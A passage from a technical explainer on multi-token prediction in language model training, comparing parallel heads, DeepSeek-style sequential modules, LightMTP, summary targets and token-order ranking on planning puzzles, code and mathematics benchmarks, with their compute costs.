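To keep the comparison with ordinary models fair, they removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added. After training, the model needs only the next-token head. It then generates one token at a time like any other model, and the discarded heads affect its output only through the changes they made to the trunk during training.

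Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that MTP helps because it gives decisive tokens more weight. Suppose a text is easy to predict except at one fork, and the tokens after the fork depend on the route taken. With k = 4, the model predicts the fork token from four earlier positions. From before the fork, it also predicts the next token three times, the one after that twice and the one after that once. Ten loss terms therefore depend on the route, compared with four for an ordinary token, so the fork's relative weight rises by a factor of 2.5, or (k + 1)/2 in general. Even with this increase, a single fork in a solution of 1,000 tokens makes up a very small share of the total weight.

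### "New Angeles" and DeepSeek's sequential modules

Parallel heads predict each position separately, so they don't represent which words belong together, even when each head's probabilities are correct. More training can't fix this. Suppose half of all texts that begin "She moved to" continue with "New York" and the other half with "Los Angeles". A perfect first head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and a perfect second head does the same for "York" and "Angeles". If a program samples both tokens at once, each from its own head, it writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter.

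Predicting the tokens separately does no harm when only the first head generates text, because "New" is already in the model's input when it predicts "York". But it limits what the extra heads can teach the trunk about planning, since they train it to predict what might come later, not which first step leads to which ending. The difference disappears in the path-star task, where only one path is correct. A story has many possible endings, and separate predictions blend them.

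The Chinese company DeepSeek avoids the blending with a different design, which it describes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead of parallel heads, it adds modules that work in sequence. For the prefix "She ate", the first module works as follows:

1. The main model computes its hidden state at "ate" and uses it to predict "an".
2. The module joins that state to the embedding of the true next token, "an". An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input.
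3. A matrix reduces the pair to the size of a normal hidden state, and a transformer block belonging to the module processes it.
4. The main model's own output layer turns the result into probabilities for "apple".

A second module would take the first one's output, combine it with the embedding of "apple" and predict the full stop. Training averages the modules' losses, multiplies the average by a weight λ and adds the result to the ordinary loss. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, uses only one such module, so it predicts two tokens at each position. λ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. As with parallel heads, developers can discard the module after training.

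Because the module receives "an" as input, it won't predict a word that fits only after "a". But giving it the true token also brings back some of the problem that MTP is supposed to solve. In the path-star example, a parallel second head has to predict node 1 when it has been given only the start of the route, 7. DeepSeek's module would also receive the 5, so in principle it could look up the arrow that starts at 5 without the main model having worked out the route. The module has only one transformer block, so training still rewards the main model for preparing useful information for it, but encourages working out the route in advance less strongly than parallel heads do.

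### How a second target can teach backward search

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, explains in detail how an extra target can lead to planning. It analyses a simplified two-layer transformer on a tiny path-star graph with two arms and a single node between the start and the goal. The input might be 3→4, 5→8, 7→3, 7→5, followed by the goal, 8, and then the start, 7. The model has to answer 5, 8. Each edge occupies two positions, one for each node.

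Two layers are enough to find the 5 by working backwards:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one just before it. The last position, which holds the start, picks up the goal, 8. In the arrow 5→8, the position that holds the 8 picks up the 5.
2. In the second layer, the last position searches the arrows for the 8 it has just picked up. It finds the arrow 5→8 and retrieves the 5 stored there.

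Ordinary training doesn't find this solution, although the network could represent it. The first layer gets its feedback through the second, which averages over all positions at the start of training. The gradient therefore increases attention to positions where the answer, 5, might be. The 5 can be almost anywhere in the list of arrows, but never in the position just before the last, which holds the goal. Huang and colleagues prove that in this setting next-token training pushes the first layer's attention away from the position this solution requires.

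With k = 2, an extra head predicts the second token of the answer, 8, from the same input. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer's output, so its feedback bypasses the untrained second layer. The 8 is always in the second-to-last position, so the first layer learns to attend there. The second layer then only has to learn the matching. Huang and colleagues call this separation of the training signals gradient decoupling.

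The proof covers a very favourable case, in which the path is so short that the token two places ahead is the goal itself and the extra head only has to copy it. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, the heads are also attached to the top of the whole trunk, not its first layer.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on graphs with five arms. With k = 3, it solved every test graph. When choosing the first node, it attended mainly to the goal, in layers three and four, so the larger network also seems to work from the goal. The next-token model attended mainly to the start, in layers seven and eight. It reached 97 per cent accuracy on the training graphs by memorising them, but only 20 per cent on new ones, which is chance for five arms. It is still unclear whether the same explanation holds for sequential modules like DeepSeek's.

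### Results on graphs and puzzles

On graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, Huang and colleagues' models reached 100 per cent accuracy with k = 2 and 500,000 training examples, while next-token models stayed at 50 per cent however much data they had. At test time, all the models generated one token at a time using only the first head, so the difference must have come from what the trunk learned.

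Removing the Clever Hans cheat could explain this result by itself. To test that, Huang and colleagues used a binary tree, in which every node along the way branches in two. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the cheat isn't available. Next-token models improved with more data and parameters, but MTP models still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. These results partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. Next-token models can learn to search when the examples reveal less of the answer, as Frydenlund argued, and a longer horizon makes the search easier to learn.

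Two puzzles gave very different results. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40)/(14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it must set seven variables to true or false so that all 45 conditions hold, each of the form "A or not B or C". The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Tokens predicted (k) | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
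| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

Predicting seven tokens removed about 86 per cent of the errors on 3-SAT but only 12 per cent of those on Countdown. One reason may be that an early mistake is harder to recover from in 3-SAT. If the conditions are random, an arbitrary setting of the variables has about a 1 in 400 chance of satisfying all 45, so a wrong first value usually leaves no correct solution. Seven tokens may also be enough to cover the entire 3-SAT answer, since there are seven variables.

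The experiments also differed in model size and training: the Countdown model had 85 million parameters and a million examples, while the 3-SAT model had 5.3 million parameters and went through 50,000 examples 300 times. Huang and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training for Countdown, but the final accuracy for 3-SAT. If the next-token model had started to memorise its 3-SAT examples by the end of training, as the one on five-arm graphs did, 10.40 per cent may understate its best accuracy. The puzzles show that MTP can help with planning, but not how much it typically helps.

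Training a model to predict a later token can also teach it a wrong step. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a minimal linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When trained to predict only the next step, the model learned only the steps in the data. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the step A→D, which never occurs in the data. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict E from A partly rewarded the step to D as well.

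Zhong and colleagues found that the same effect can be useful in small transformers that navigated graphs. MTP made hidden states more alike when they led to the same later token. On random graphs, similarity above a random baseline rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for states that shared the token two steps ahead. Grouping states by where they lead helps with planning, but a model that relies only on the destination may pick a step that isn't allowed.

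### Code, ordinary text and larger models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on code, and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The largest MTP model solved 12 per cent more problems than its next-token counterpart on HumanEval and 17 per cent more on MBPP, but the smallest models did worse with MTP. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt by models with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of code. It includes APPS, a harder set, here limited to its introductory problems.

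| Tokens predicted (k) | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

A longer horizon helped only up to a point. Predicting four tokens worked best on two of the tests, and predicting eight gave worse results on HumanEval than predicting one. The gain also shrank with more training. After a trillion training tokens, four-token prediction was still 2.4 points ahead of next-token prediction on MBPP but level with it on HumanEval.

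The largest improvement came from a model trained on single bytes instead of tokens. Predicting eight bytes ahead raised its MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 per cent, whereas predicting 32 bytes ahead raised it only to 23.0. A token in this data averaged about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes are about three tokens. For both byte and token models, the best horizon on these problems was only a few tokens, much shorter than the distance between the choice of δ in a proof and the line that depends on it.

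Results on ordinary text were mixed. After training on 200 billion tokens, two-token prediction made no difference on multiple-choice tests, and four-token prediction lowered scores slightly. Both improved summaries, though by less as the training data grew. On school mathematics problems, two-token prediction did better than next-token prediction after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion, and four-token prediction did worse at both points.

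Another experiment by Gloeckle and colleagues suggests why an early advantage might fade. They trained small models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete a made-up name, two tokens long, that had already appeared in the story. Models with up to 30 million parameters learned this skill much better with two-token prediction, but the advantage disappeared from 100 million parameters. It also disappeared for all but the two smallest sizes when the researchers mixed in a large share of text from books. For this skill, MTP made up for a shortage of capacity or of good examples, but a larger model or better data could do the same with next-token training.

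DeepSeek repeated the comparison at a larger scale, using one extra module that it removed before testing. Its smaller model had 15.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and its larger one had 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 540 billion tokens. Scores are in per cent, except in the last row, where lower is better.

| Test | Smaller, ordinary | Smaller, MTP | Larger, ordinary | Larger, MTP |
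|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Bits per byte on unseen text | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Most scores rose, but by very different amounts. The larger model gained 9.2 points on HumanEval and 0.6 on MBPP, although both test short programs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 9.2 points means about 15 more problems solved, and chance may account for part of it.

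Bits per byte, which measures the average next-token loss, hardly changed, so MTP improved the answers without noticeably improving the models' text prediction. It may have helped mainly at a few decisive tokens, which have little effect on the average, but DeepSeek didn't test this. The MTP models also used more computation in training, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's comparison ignores the extra training time.

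*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports smaller but steadier gains. It compared two models, one trained with MTP and one without, that each used 8 billion parameters at a time and had trained on a trillion tokens. The MTP model did better on all seven tests, by an average of about 1.6 percentage points, or 2.4 per cent in relative terms. Nvidia credits MTP with strengthening multi-step reasoning, but the model also improved on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense. A richer training signal could explain such broad gains without any planning. *KORMo* (2025) tested DeepSeek's objective on a 1-billion-parameter model and found slightly lower average scores than with next-token training.

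### Quality or speed in deployed models

DeepSeek introduced its MTP module mainly to improve the main model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the strategy "without modification". According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the Chinese open models MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next use the same sequential architecture. Nvidia uses MTP in the larger models of its Nemotron 3 family. MTP is therefore common among the leading open models of 2025 and 2026, though usually with a horizon of only two or three tokens.

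Developers can also keep the extra module to speed up generation through speculative decoding. The module drafts a token beyond the one the main model has just chosen. On its next pass, the main model checks the draft and accepts or replaces it. If it accepts the draft, it has produced two tokens in one pass. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80 to 90 per cent of these drafts and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. Gloeckle and colleagues reached three times the normal speed on code with four heads.

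If the main model checks the drafted tokens exactly, the final text follows its own distribution, so using MTP to draft tokens doesn't make the model plan any better. A high acceptance rate isn't evidence of planning either. It mostly reflects how easy many tokens are to predict once the previous token is known, and the 10 to 20 per cent of drafts that fail can easily include a fork, where the text could continue in several ways.

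Nvidia's reports give both quality and speed as reasons for using MTP, with increasing emphasis on speed. The Nemotron 3 white paper says the MTP layers are meant to speed up text generation and calls the improvement in quality "modest". *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives both quality and speed as aims. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents the MTP head as support for speculative decoding. Nvidia also uses the drafts to generate rollouts faster during reinforcement learning, so MTP can speed up training on longer outcomes even where it does little to improve the model's foresight directly.

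### The training text stays fixed

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multi-token prediction (MTP) reduces the mismatch between teacher forcing and generation. This is partly right. The model predicts "apple" from "She ate" without the true "an" as input, much as it generates text without the correct tokens as input. But the prefix still comes from the training data rather than the model's own output.

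The mismatch returns when the model uses its extra predictions. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes how errors build up within a block of predicted tokens, because the model's own predictions replace the true prefix it had in training. Nvidia met the same problem when it applied a single MTP head several times in a row to draft longer passages, so for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) it trained the head further on rollouts, with the main model's next-token distribution as the target. This makes the drafts more accurate, but the target measures only agreement with the main model and doesn't account for how good the finished passage is.

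So MTP training is still what janus called consequence-blind. At a fork, a longer horizon adds penalties for failing to predict later tokens on the correct route, but no part of the loss depends on where the wrong route would have led.

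## What predicting further ahead costs, and cheaper forms of it

MTP needs no rollouts, so it avoids the largest source of extra computation in training with a longer horizon. But every extra token it predicts adds a set of outputs to compute and takes up some of the model's capacity. Developers can keep the added computation fairly low, but the demand on capacity is harder to avoid, so several research groups have trained the model to predict something easier than the exact tokens.

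### Memory for the extra outputs

At every position, an output head produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 131,072, that is about 1.07 billion scores, or 4 GiB of memory at four bytes each. Four heads need 16 GiB if the program holds all their scores at once, and the gradients for those scores need another 16 GiB. The hidden states that the heads take as input have 4,096 numbers per token and need only 128 MiB.

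Gloeckle and colleagues save memory by running the heads one after another:

1. The trunk processes the batch, and the program keeps its final hidden states.
2. The first head computes its scores and its loss, and the program works backwards from that loss as far as the trunk's final states.
3. The program keeps the resulting gradient, which is only as large as the hidden states, and deletes the scores.
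4. Each of the other heads does the same in turn, and the program adds its gradient to the stored one.
5. The program works back through the trunk once, using the total.

The model learns exactly what it would if all the heads ran together, because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. The scores take up at most 4 GiB, however many heads there are.

### Compute and training time

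Running the heads in turn saves memory but not calculation. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, give a formula for the extra work. If each hidden state has D numbers, the vocabulary has V tokens and the model predicts N tokens at a time, parallel heads add

(N − 1)(24D² + 2DV)

operations per token when the model reads the text. The first term is the transformer layer in each head, and the second is the conversion to vocabulary scores. With D = 4,096 and V = 131,072, one extra head takes 1.48 billion operations, nearly three quarters of them for the scores. In a model with 32 layers of this width, predicting four tokens instead of one would increase the work by about 32 per cent.

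Gloeckle and colleagues offset part of this by removing a trunk layer for each head they added. Training still took 2 to 7 per cent longer with two-token prediction and 7 to 22 per cent longer with four-token prediction, and the smallest model slowed down most. They attribute the slowdown to how their software moved parameters between processors and expect a better implementation to remove it. The extra vocabulary scores would still require some computation, though.

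The overhead is larger when the trunk keeps its full depth. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models with about 1.4 billion parameters and added the heads on top. The linear heads in the table each use a single matrix instead of a transformer layer.

| Training | Extra parameters | Training tokens (billions) | GPU-hours | Time per token, relative to ordinary |
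|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | – | 8.76 | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| Four tokens, parallel heads | 6.1% | 9.78 | 37.9 | 1.39 |
| Four tokens, linear heads | 10.9% | 10.57 | 37.9 | 1.28 |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek-style modules | 7.2% | 9.95 | 37.4 | 1.34 |

The total time rose by more than half, partly because Czinczoll and colleagues trained models with more parameters on more tokens. The last column, which excludes this effect, still shows an increase of 28 to 39 per cent.

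### Why distant tokens teach less

Zuhri and colleagues tested how difficulty grows with distance by training a 16-million-parameter transformer with 16 heads, each predicting one token further ahead than the last. Tokens further ahead had higher losses, which also fell more slowly during training.

Training can't remove all of this loss, because writers can continue the same text in different ways. Suppose "apple" comes two places after "She ate" in 5 per cent of texts, and the extra head gives it exactly that probability. When "apple" does appear there, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for "apple" is −0.95, and training pushes that score up. In the other 95 per cent of texts the slope is 0.05, and training pushes the score down a little. These pushes cancel on average, so the head has nothing more to learn about this word. But they don't cancel within every batch, and the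 remainder disturbs the trunk's parameters.

Gloeckle and colleagues separate the useful part of the extra loss from the rest. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it, and let H stand for entropy, the lowest average penalty that any predictor could reach. The limit for two-token prediction is then

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2 I(X; Y) + H(Y | X),

where I(X; Y) is the information that the two tokens share. Next-token prediction counts this shared information once, so two-token prediction doubles its weight. Gloeckle and colleagues set the last term aside because it appears again at the next position, where the model has read X. It is still part of the loss at the current position, however. If the text continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the last term is zero, since the first word settles the second. If it continues with "an" and then any of 20 equally likely foods, the term is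 3.00, and nothing the trunk computes at "ate" can reduce it.

### Competition with the next token

Extra heads put more demands on the limited capacity of each hidden state. In Czinczoll and colleagues' tests, every model that predicted exact tokens further ahead was worse than the ordinary model at predicting the next one. On unseen text, the ordinary model needed about 0.751 bits per byte, compared with 0.776 for parallel heads and 0.817 for DeepSeek-style modules, even though the latter two were trained on more text.

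DeepSeek saw no such decline in its own, much larger models, but it used one module with a low weight that fell during training, while Czinczoll and colleagues used three modules with a weight of 1. Their result suggests that weighting distant tokens heavily can harm models of the size they trained, but it doesn't test DeepSeek's recipe. DeepSeek-style modules also did suspiciously badly for Zuhri and colleagues. After further training on mathematics, their 1.8-billion-parameter model with these modules solved 2.65 per cent of the GSM8K school problems, against 39.20 per cent for the next-token model. They suspect overfitting.

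Small models have the least capacity to spare. Gloeckle and colleagues trained six sizes on code and counted the percentage of problems that each solved at the first attempt:

| Parameters | MBPP, 1 token | MBPP, 2 tokens | MBPP, 4 tokens | HumanEval, 1 token | HumanEval, 2 tokens | HumanEval, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
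| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 |

Four-token prediction clearly hurt the two smallest models. At 1.3 billion parameters, it helped slightly when the model had one attempt at each problem but hurt slightly when it had 100. Czinczoll and colleagues summarise these results as harm below roughly 3 billion parameters, which is less precise than the data. The four-token models also had three fewer trunk layers, because those layers were used for the prediction heads. Three layers are a larger share of a small network, so the shallower trunk may account for some of the harm.

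The pattern may not hold outside code. Zuhri and colleagues found that four-token prediction beat next-token prediction on four of nine general language tests at 340 million parameters, but on only two at 7 billion. If there is a size at which MTP begins to help, it depends on the task.

### Weights and curricula

DeepSeek's falling weight is a mild form of curriculum, a schedule that changes the training task over time. A curriculum can also go in the opposite order, starting with next-token prediction and adding more distant tokens later.

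Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on four-token prediction, on competition programming problems. It did best when the fine-tuning used only next-token prediction. Continuing with four tokens came second, and a model that had only ever predicted next tokens came last. They also tried adding four-token prediction to a Llama 2 model that had already finished ordinary pretraining. After 200 billion tokens of code, it solved 27.9 per cent of HumanEval, compared with 31.4 per cent for a version trained on the same amount of code with next-token prediction only. Giving the heads three layers of their own, so that the trunk kept all of its layers, raised this only to 28.7 per cent, though it did help on MBPP.

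So it seems safer to drop the extra targets late than to introduce them late. That agrees with the result on made-up names in children's stories, where MTP helped models acquire a skill but lost its advantage once they had it. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the new loss changed Llama 2 too abruptly, and introducing it gradually might have worked better, but they didn't try that.

### LightMTP

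Zhong and colleagues found that MTP can strengthen steps that never occur in the data. To correct this, they keep the exact-token targets but also train each extra prediction to match the hidden state that the model computes when it reaches that point in the text. This ties the prediction to the tokens leading up to the target as well as to the target itself. They report fewer illegal shortcuts on artificial graphs and on taxi routes in Manhattan.

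LightMTP drops the exact distant tokens and keeps only the hidden states as extra targets. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and predicts each next token in the ordinary way.
2. A small two-layer network takes the final hidden state at one position and predicts the state at a later position, as computed two thirds of the way up the trunk.
3. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the actual state, so it is zero when they point the same way.
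4. The gradient changes the state that makes the prediction but not the one that serves as the target.

One version predicts the state k places ahead, and another predicts all of the next k states together. Unlike DeepSeek's module, the small network isn't given the true tokens in between, so it can't use them as a shortcut. It needs little compute because it doesn't calculate vocabulary scores. It adds at most 1 per cent to the parameters and 4 to 5 per cent to the training time per token.

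A model could make its hidden states trivial to predict by making them all alike. The next-token loss discourages this, because identical states would give the same prediction for every next word. Czinczoll and colleagues also tried explicitly penalizing similar states, but this made next-token prediction worse.

The table compares LightMTP with the other objectives, in per cent. The Countdown puzzles here have targets the model never saw in training. CORE is an average over 22 general language tests. The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved in five attempts.

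| Training | Countdown, k = 8 | CORE, k = 4 | GSM8K, k = 4 | MBPP, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 46.4 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 5.0 |
| Parallel heads | 58.1 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 4.8 |
| Linear heads | 58.9 | 39.9 | 41.9 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 55.1 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 0.2 |
| LightMTP, one state | 56.7 | 40.1 | 43.8 | 5.3 |
| LightMTP, all k states | 56.1 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 6.9 |

LightMTP gained about 10 points on Countdown, slightly less than the parallel and linear heads, but without their losses on general language. Czinczoll and colleagues also counted dead ends directly by checking, after each equation the model wrote, whether the target was still reachable. Models trained with LightMTP, parallel heads or DeepSeek-style modules entered fewer dead ends than the next-token model. The Countdown models used their own vocabulary, in which every whole number below 10,000 is a single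 token, so these results don't show that LightMTP improves planning in ordinary text.

The gains on text are small. The GSM8K figures count a problem as solved if the right number appears anywhere in the output. When the answer also had to follow the required format, the next-token model scored 4.9 per cent and the better version of LightMTP scored 5.7 per cent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On MBPP, fewer of LightMTP's failed programs had faults such as undefined names than the next-token model's. One next-token model defined "divisor" and then referred to "dividor" a few tokens later. But programs that ran and gave the wrong answer made up about 60 per cent of failures under both kinds of training. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that MTP improves local coherence but not necessarily the model's understanding of the task.

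### Summaries of the later text

LightMTP predicts at most ten tokens ahead. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover much more of the text without adding a head for each token. It gives the model a single extra head that predicts a summary of what follows.

The simpler of their two summaries is a bag of words. The head predicts which tokens will occur in a window of, say, 100 tokens, but not where or in what order. It gives every token in the vocabulary a separate probability of appearing, and the loss can give more weight to rare, informative tokens. After "She ate", the model would have to predict "apple" somewhere in the window, even if several adjectives came first.

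For the other summary, Mahajan and colleagues train a second language model to read text backwards from the end, predicting each preceding token. The forward model's extra head learns to predict this reversed model's hidden state once it has read back to a given point. Because the reversed model is trained to predict the token just before that point, its state should mostly hold the parts of the later text that are relevant to that token.

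Two artificial tasks show why this selection matters. On path-star graphs with two arms, the bag of words gave perfect accuracy, while predicting one extra token failed. In the other task, the model had to write several unrelated groups of siblings, each followed by their parent. The bag of words sped up learning only when there were few groups, because with many groups most of the later text was unrelated to the current group. The reversed model's summary helped regardless of the number of groups.

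Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table gives their scores in per cent. The ARC tests are school science questions, and the other columns show the share of problems solved in 16 attempts.

| Extra target | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 47.8 |
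| One more token | 73.6 | 55.2 | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| Random token, up to 32 ahead | 56.4 | 37.9 | 59.8 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 45.9 |
| Bag of words, 12 tokens | 73.7 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Bag of words, 100 tokens | 66.2 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 67.1 | 50.0 |
| Reversed model's summary | 76.6 | 55.9 | 70.5 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 54.1 |

The third row is the clearest evidence against using exact distant tokens as targets. Moving the single extra target further away lowered every score and left the model worse than one with no extra target. Neither bag of words hurt performance nearly as much. Mahajan and colleagues stress that both did better in mathematics than predicting one more token, but neither beat plain next-token training there.

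The reversed model's summary did better than next-token training on five of the six tests, though the gain on MATH is smaller than the uncertainty. It also roughly doubled the total compute, because the reversed model was as large as the forward one and trained for as long. Mahajan and colleagues leave this extra compute out of their comparison because it is needed only once. They argue that using more compute per token makes sense because developers are running short of text faster than of compute. When they repeated 50 billion tokens 20 times instead of using a trillion different ones, every objective with an extra target beat next-token training. But they didn't test a larger next-token model, which a developer could also train with twice the compute.

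The gains were less consistent in smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's design did better on most tests outside mathematics. Czinczoll and colleagues built their own 1.4-billion-parameter version with a simpler head and a different loss. It roughly matched next-token training on general language but became unstable on Countdown, where three runs ended at 39.2, 17.7 and 47.7 per cent.

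*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) concludes in its review of related work that targets of this kind can make pretraining considerably more sample-efficient. This means the model learns more from the same text, but not necessarily more from the same compute.

### The order of coming tokens

Zuhri and colleagues train the model to rank tokens by how soon each will appear. For a window of W tokens, a token that first appears d places ahead gets a score of W − d, and tokens that don't appear get no credit. In the apple sentence, with a window of four, the targets after "She ate" are 3 for "an", 2 for "apple" and 1 for the full stop. A second vocabulary matrix turns the model's final hidden state into predicted scores. The loss converts the predicted scores and the target scores into two sets of weights, each adding up to one, and compares them.

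The only added computation is multiplication by this matrix, which takes 2DV operations per token. For the 32-layer model, that is about 8 per cent more computation, compared with 32 per cent for four-token prediction. A longer window does not increase the number of operations the matrix requires.

A longer window may not add much foresight either. The conversion makes each weight proportional to e^(W − d), so the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each further position. If the coming tokens are all different, the next one gets 63 per cent of the weight, and the three after it get 23, 9 and 3 per cent. All later tokens share the remaining 2 per cent, even when the window covers thousands of tokens. This would explain why windows of 4 and 4,096 tokens gave similar results in 340-million-parameter models.

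On path-star graphs with five arms and paths of length five, the method still solved every test graph, while four-token prediction stayed at chance. A closely related ranking loss was the most reliable of the changes Frydenlund tried on the same task.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the next-token model on seven of nine general language tests. Its largest gain, from 24.3 to 30.9 per cent, was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and is hard to attribute to planning. Results on mathematics and code, after further training on each, were mixed. At 7 billion parameters, the mathematics scores rose from 53.5 to 55.6 per cent on GSM8K and fell from 21.7 to 20.4 on MATH. The code scores improved on MBPP and got slightly worse on HumanEval.

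Zuhri and colleagues also tried different weights for the two losses and got the best results on most tests when the ranking loss had 90 per cent of the weight. DeepSeek, which predicts exact future tokens, gave that loss the smaller weight. Ranking probably competes less with next-token prediction, because the next token makes up 63 per cent of the ranking target, and this could explain the difference.

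### Reading from the end

The Belief State Transformer, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, also reads text backwards. As Mahajan and colleagues describe it, one encoder reads the start of a text (the prefix) forwards, and another reads the end (the suffix) backwards. The model learns to predict both the token after the prefix and the token before the suffix. This is meant to produce a compact "belief state", a summary of the prefix that contains everything relevant to what can follow.

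In the path-star example, a model that reads the suffix "8" has to predict 1, and one that reads "1, 8" has to predict 5. In ordinary training, the Clever Hans cheat makes these backward steps unnecessary. When the model writes new text, however, it has no later text to read, so training with suffixes helps only if the forward encoder has learned to anticipate the ending.

The suffix can extend back from the end of the text, so the horizon has no fixed limit. The design needs a second encoder and creates many more possible training examples. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 1,000 prefixes but roughly half a million pairs of a prefix and a later suffix, and a developer has to process them all or choose a sample. Mahajan, Zuhri, Czinczoll and their colleagues all left this design out of their experiments, so there is no direct comparison with the other objectives at their scale.

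### Reach, cost and results compared

| Extra target | How far ahead | Added training cost | Largest model | Results outside puzzles, against next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later hidden states (LightMTP) | Up to 10 tokens | 4–5% more time per token | 1.4 billion | Level on general language, small gains on code and mathematics |
| Bag of words | 12 or 100 tokens | One extra head | 8 billion | Better on four of six tests with 12 tokens, two with 100 |
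| Reversed model's summary | To the end of the text | About double the compute | 8 billion | Better on five of six tests |
| Token order | In effect, about four tokens | About 8% more operations | 7 billion | Better on seven of nine general tests, mixed on mathematics and code |

Among the objectives that look far ahead, the reversed model's summary has the strongest results at scale, but it also takes by far the most compute. The two objectives that take the least compute look only a few tokens ahead. Their results show that a model can learn from nearby tokens without the usual harm to next-token prediction, but not that it can learn, with little extra compute, to prepare for a line of a proof hundreds of tokens away.

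The less demanding targets also give up most of the generation speedup that attracts developers to MTP. The heads for hidden states and summaries don't produce an ordered list of tokens, so they can't draft text for the main model to check. A ranking head can, but in 7-billion-parameter models it yielded only about 1.5 tokens per pass, compared with up to 2.5 for parallel heads and 3.0 for DeepSeek-style modules. A developer who wants fast generation would have to train an MTP head as well.

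## Scoring whole passages that the model writes itself

Objectives built on a fixed text never expose a model to the consequences of its own mistakes, no matter how many tokens ahead they cover. To learn from those consequences, the model has to train on rollouts, which are passages it writes itself. A program scores each rollout as a whole, and training raises or lowers the probability of every token in it according to the score.

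### The policy gradient at a fork

Call the rollout y, its tokens y₁ to y_T and its reward R(y). Training tries to raise J, the average reward over everything the model might write. A checker's verdict of "right" or "wrong" has no slope that training could follow, but the probability of each rollout does. This gives the policy gradient:

∇J = average over rollouts of (R(y) − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

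The sum is what teacher forcing would compute if the rollout were a training text. The word the model chose takes the place of the target, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The factor before the sum sets the direction and size of the change. The baseline b is usually the average reward, so rollouts with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

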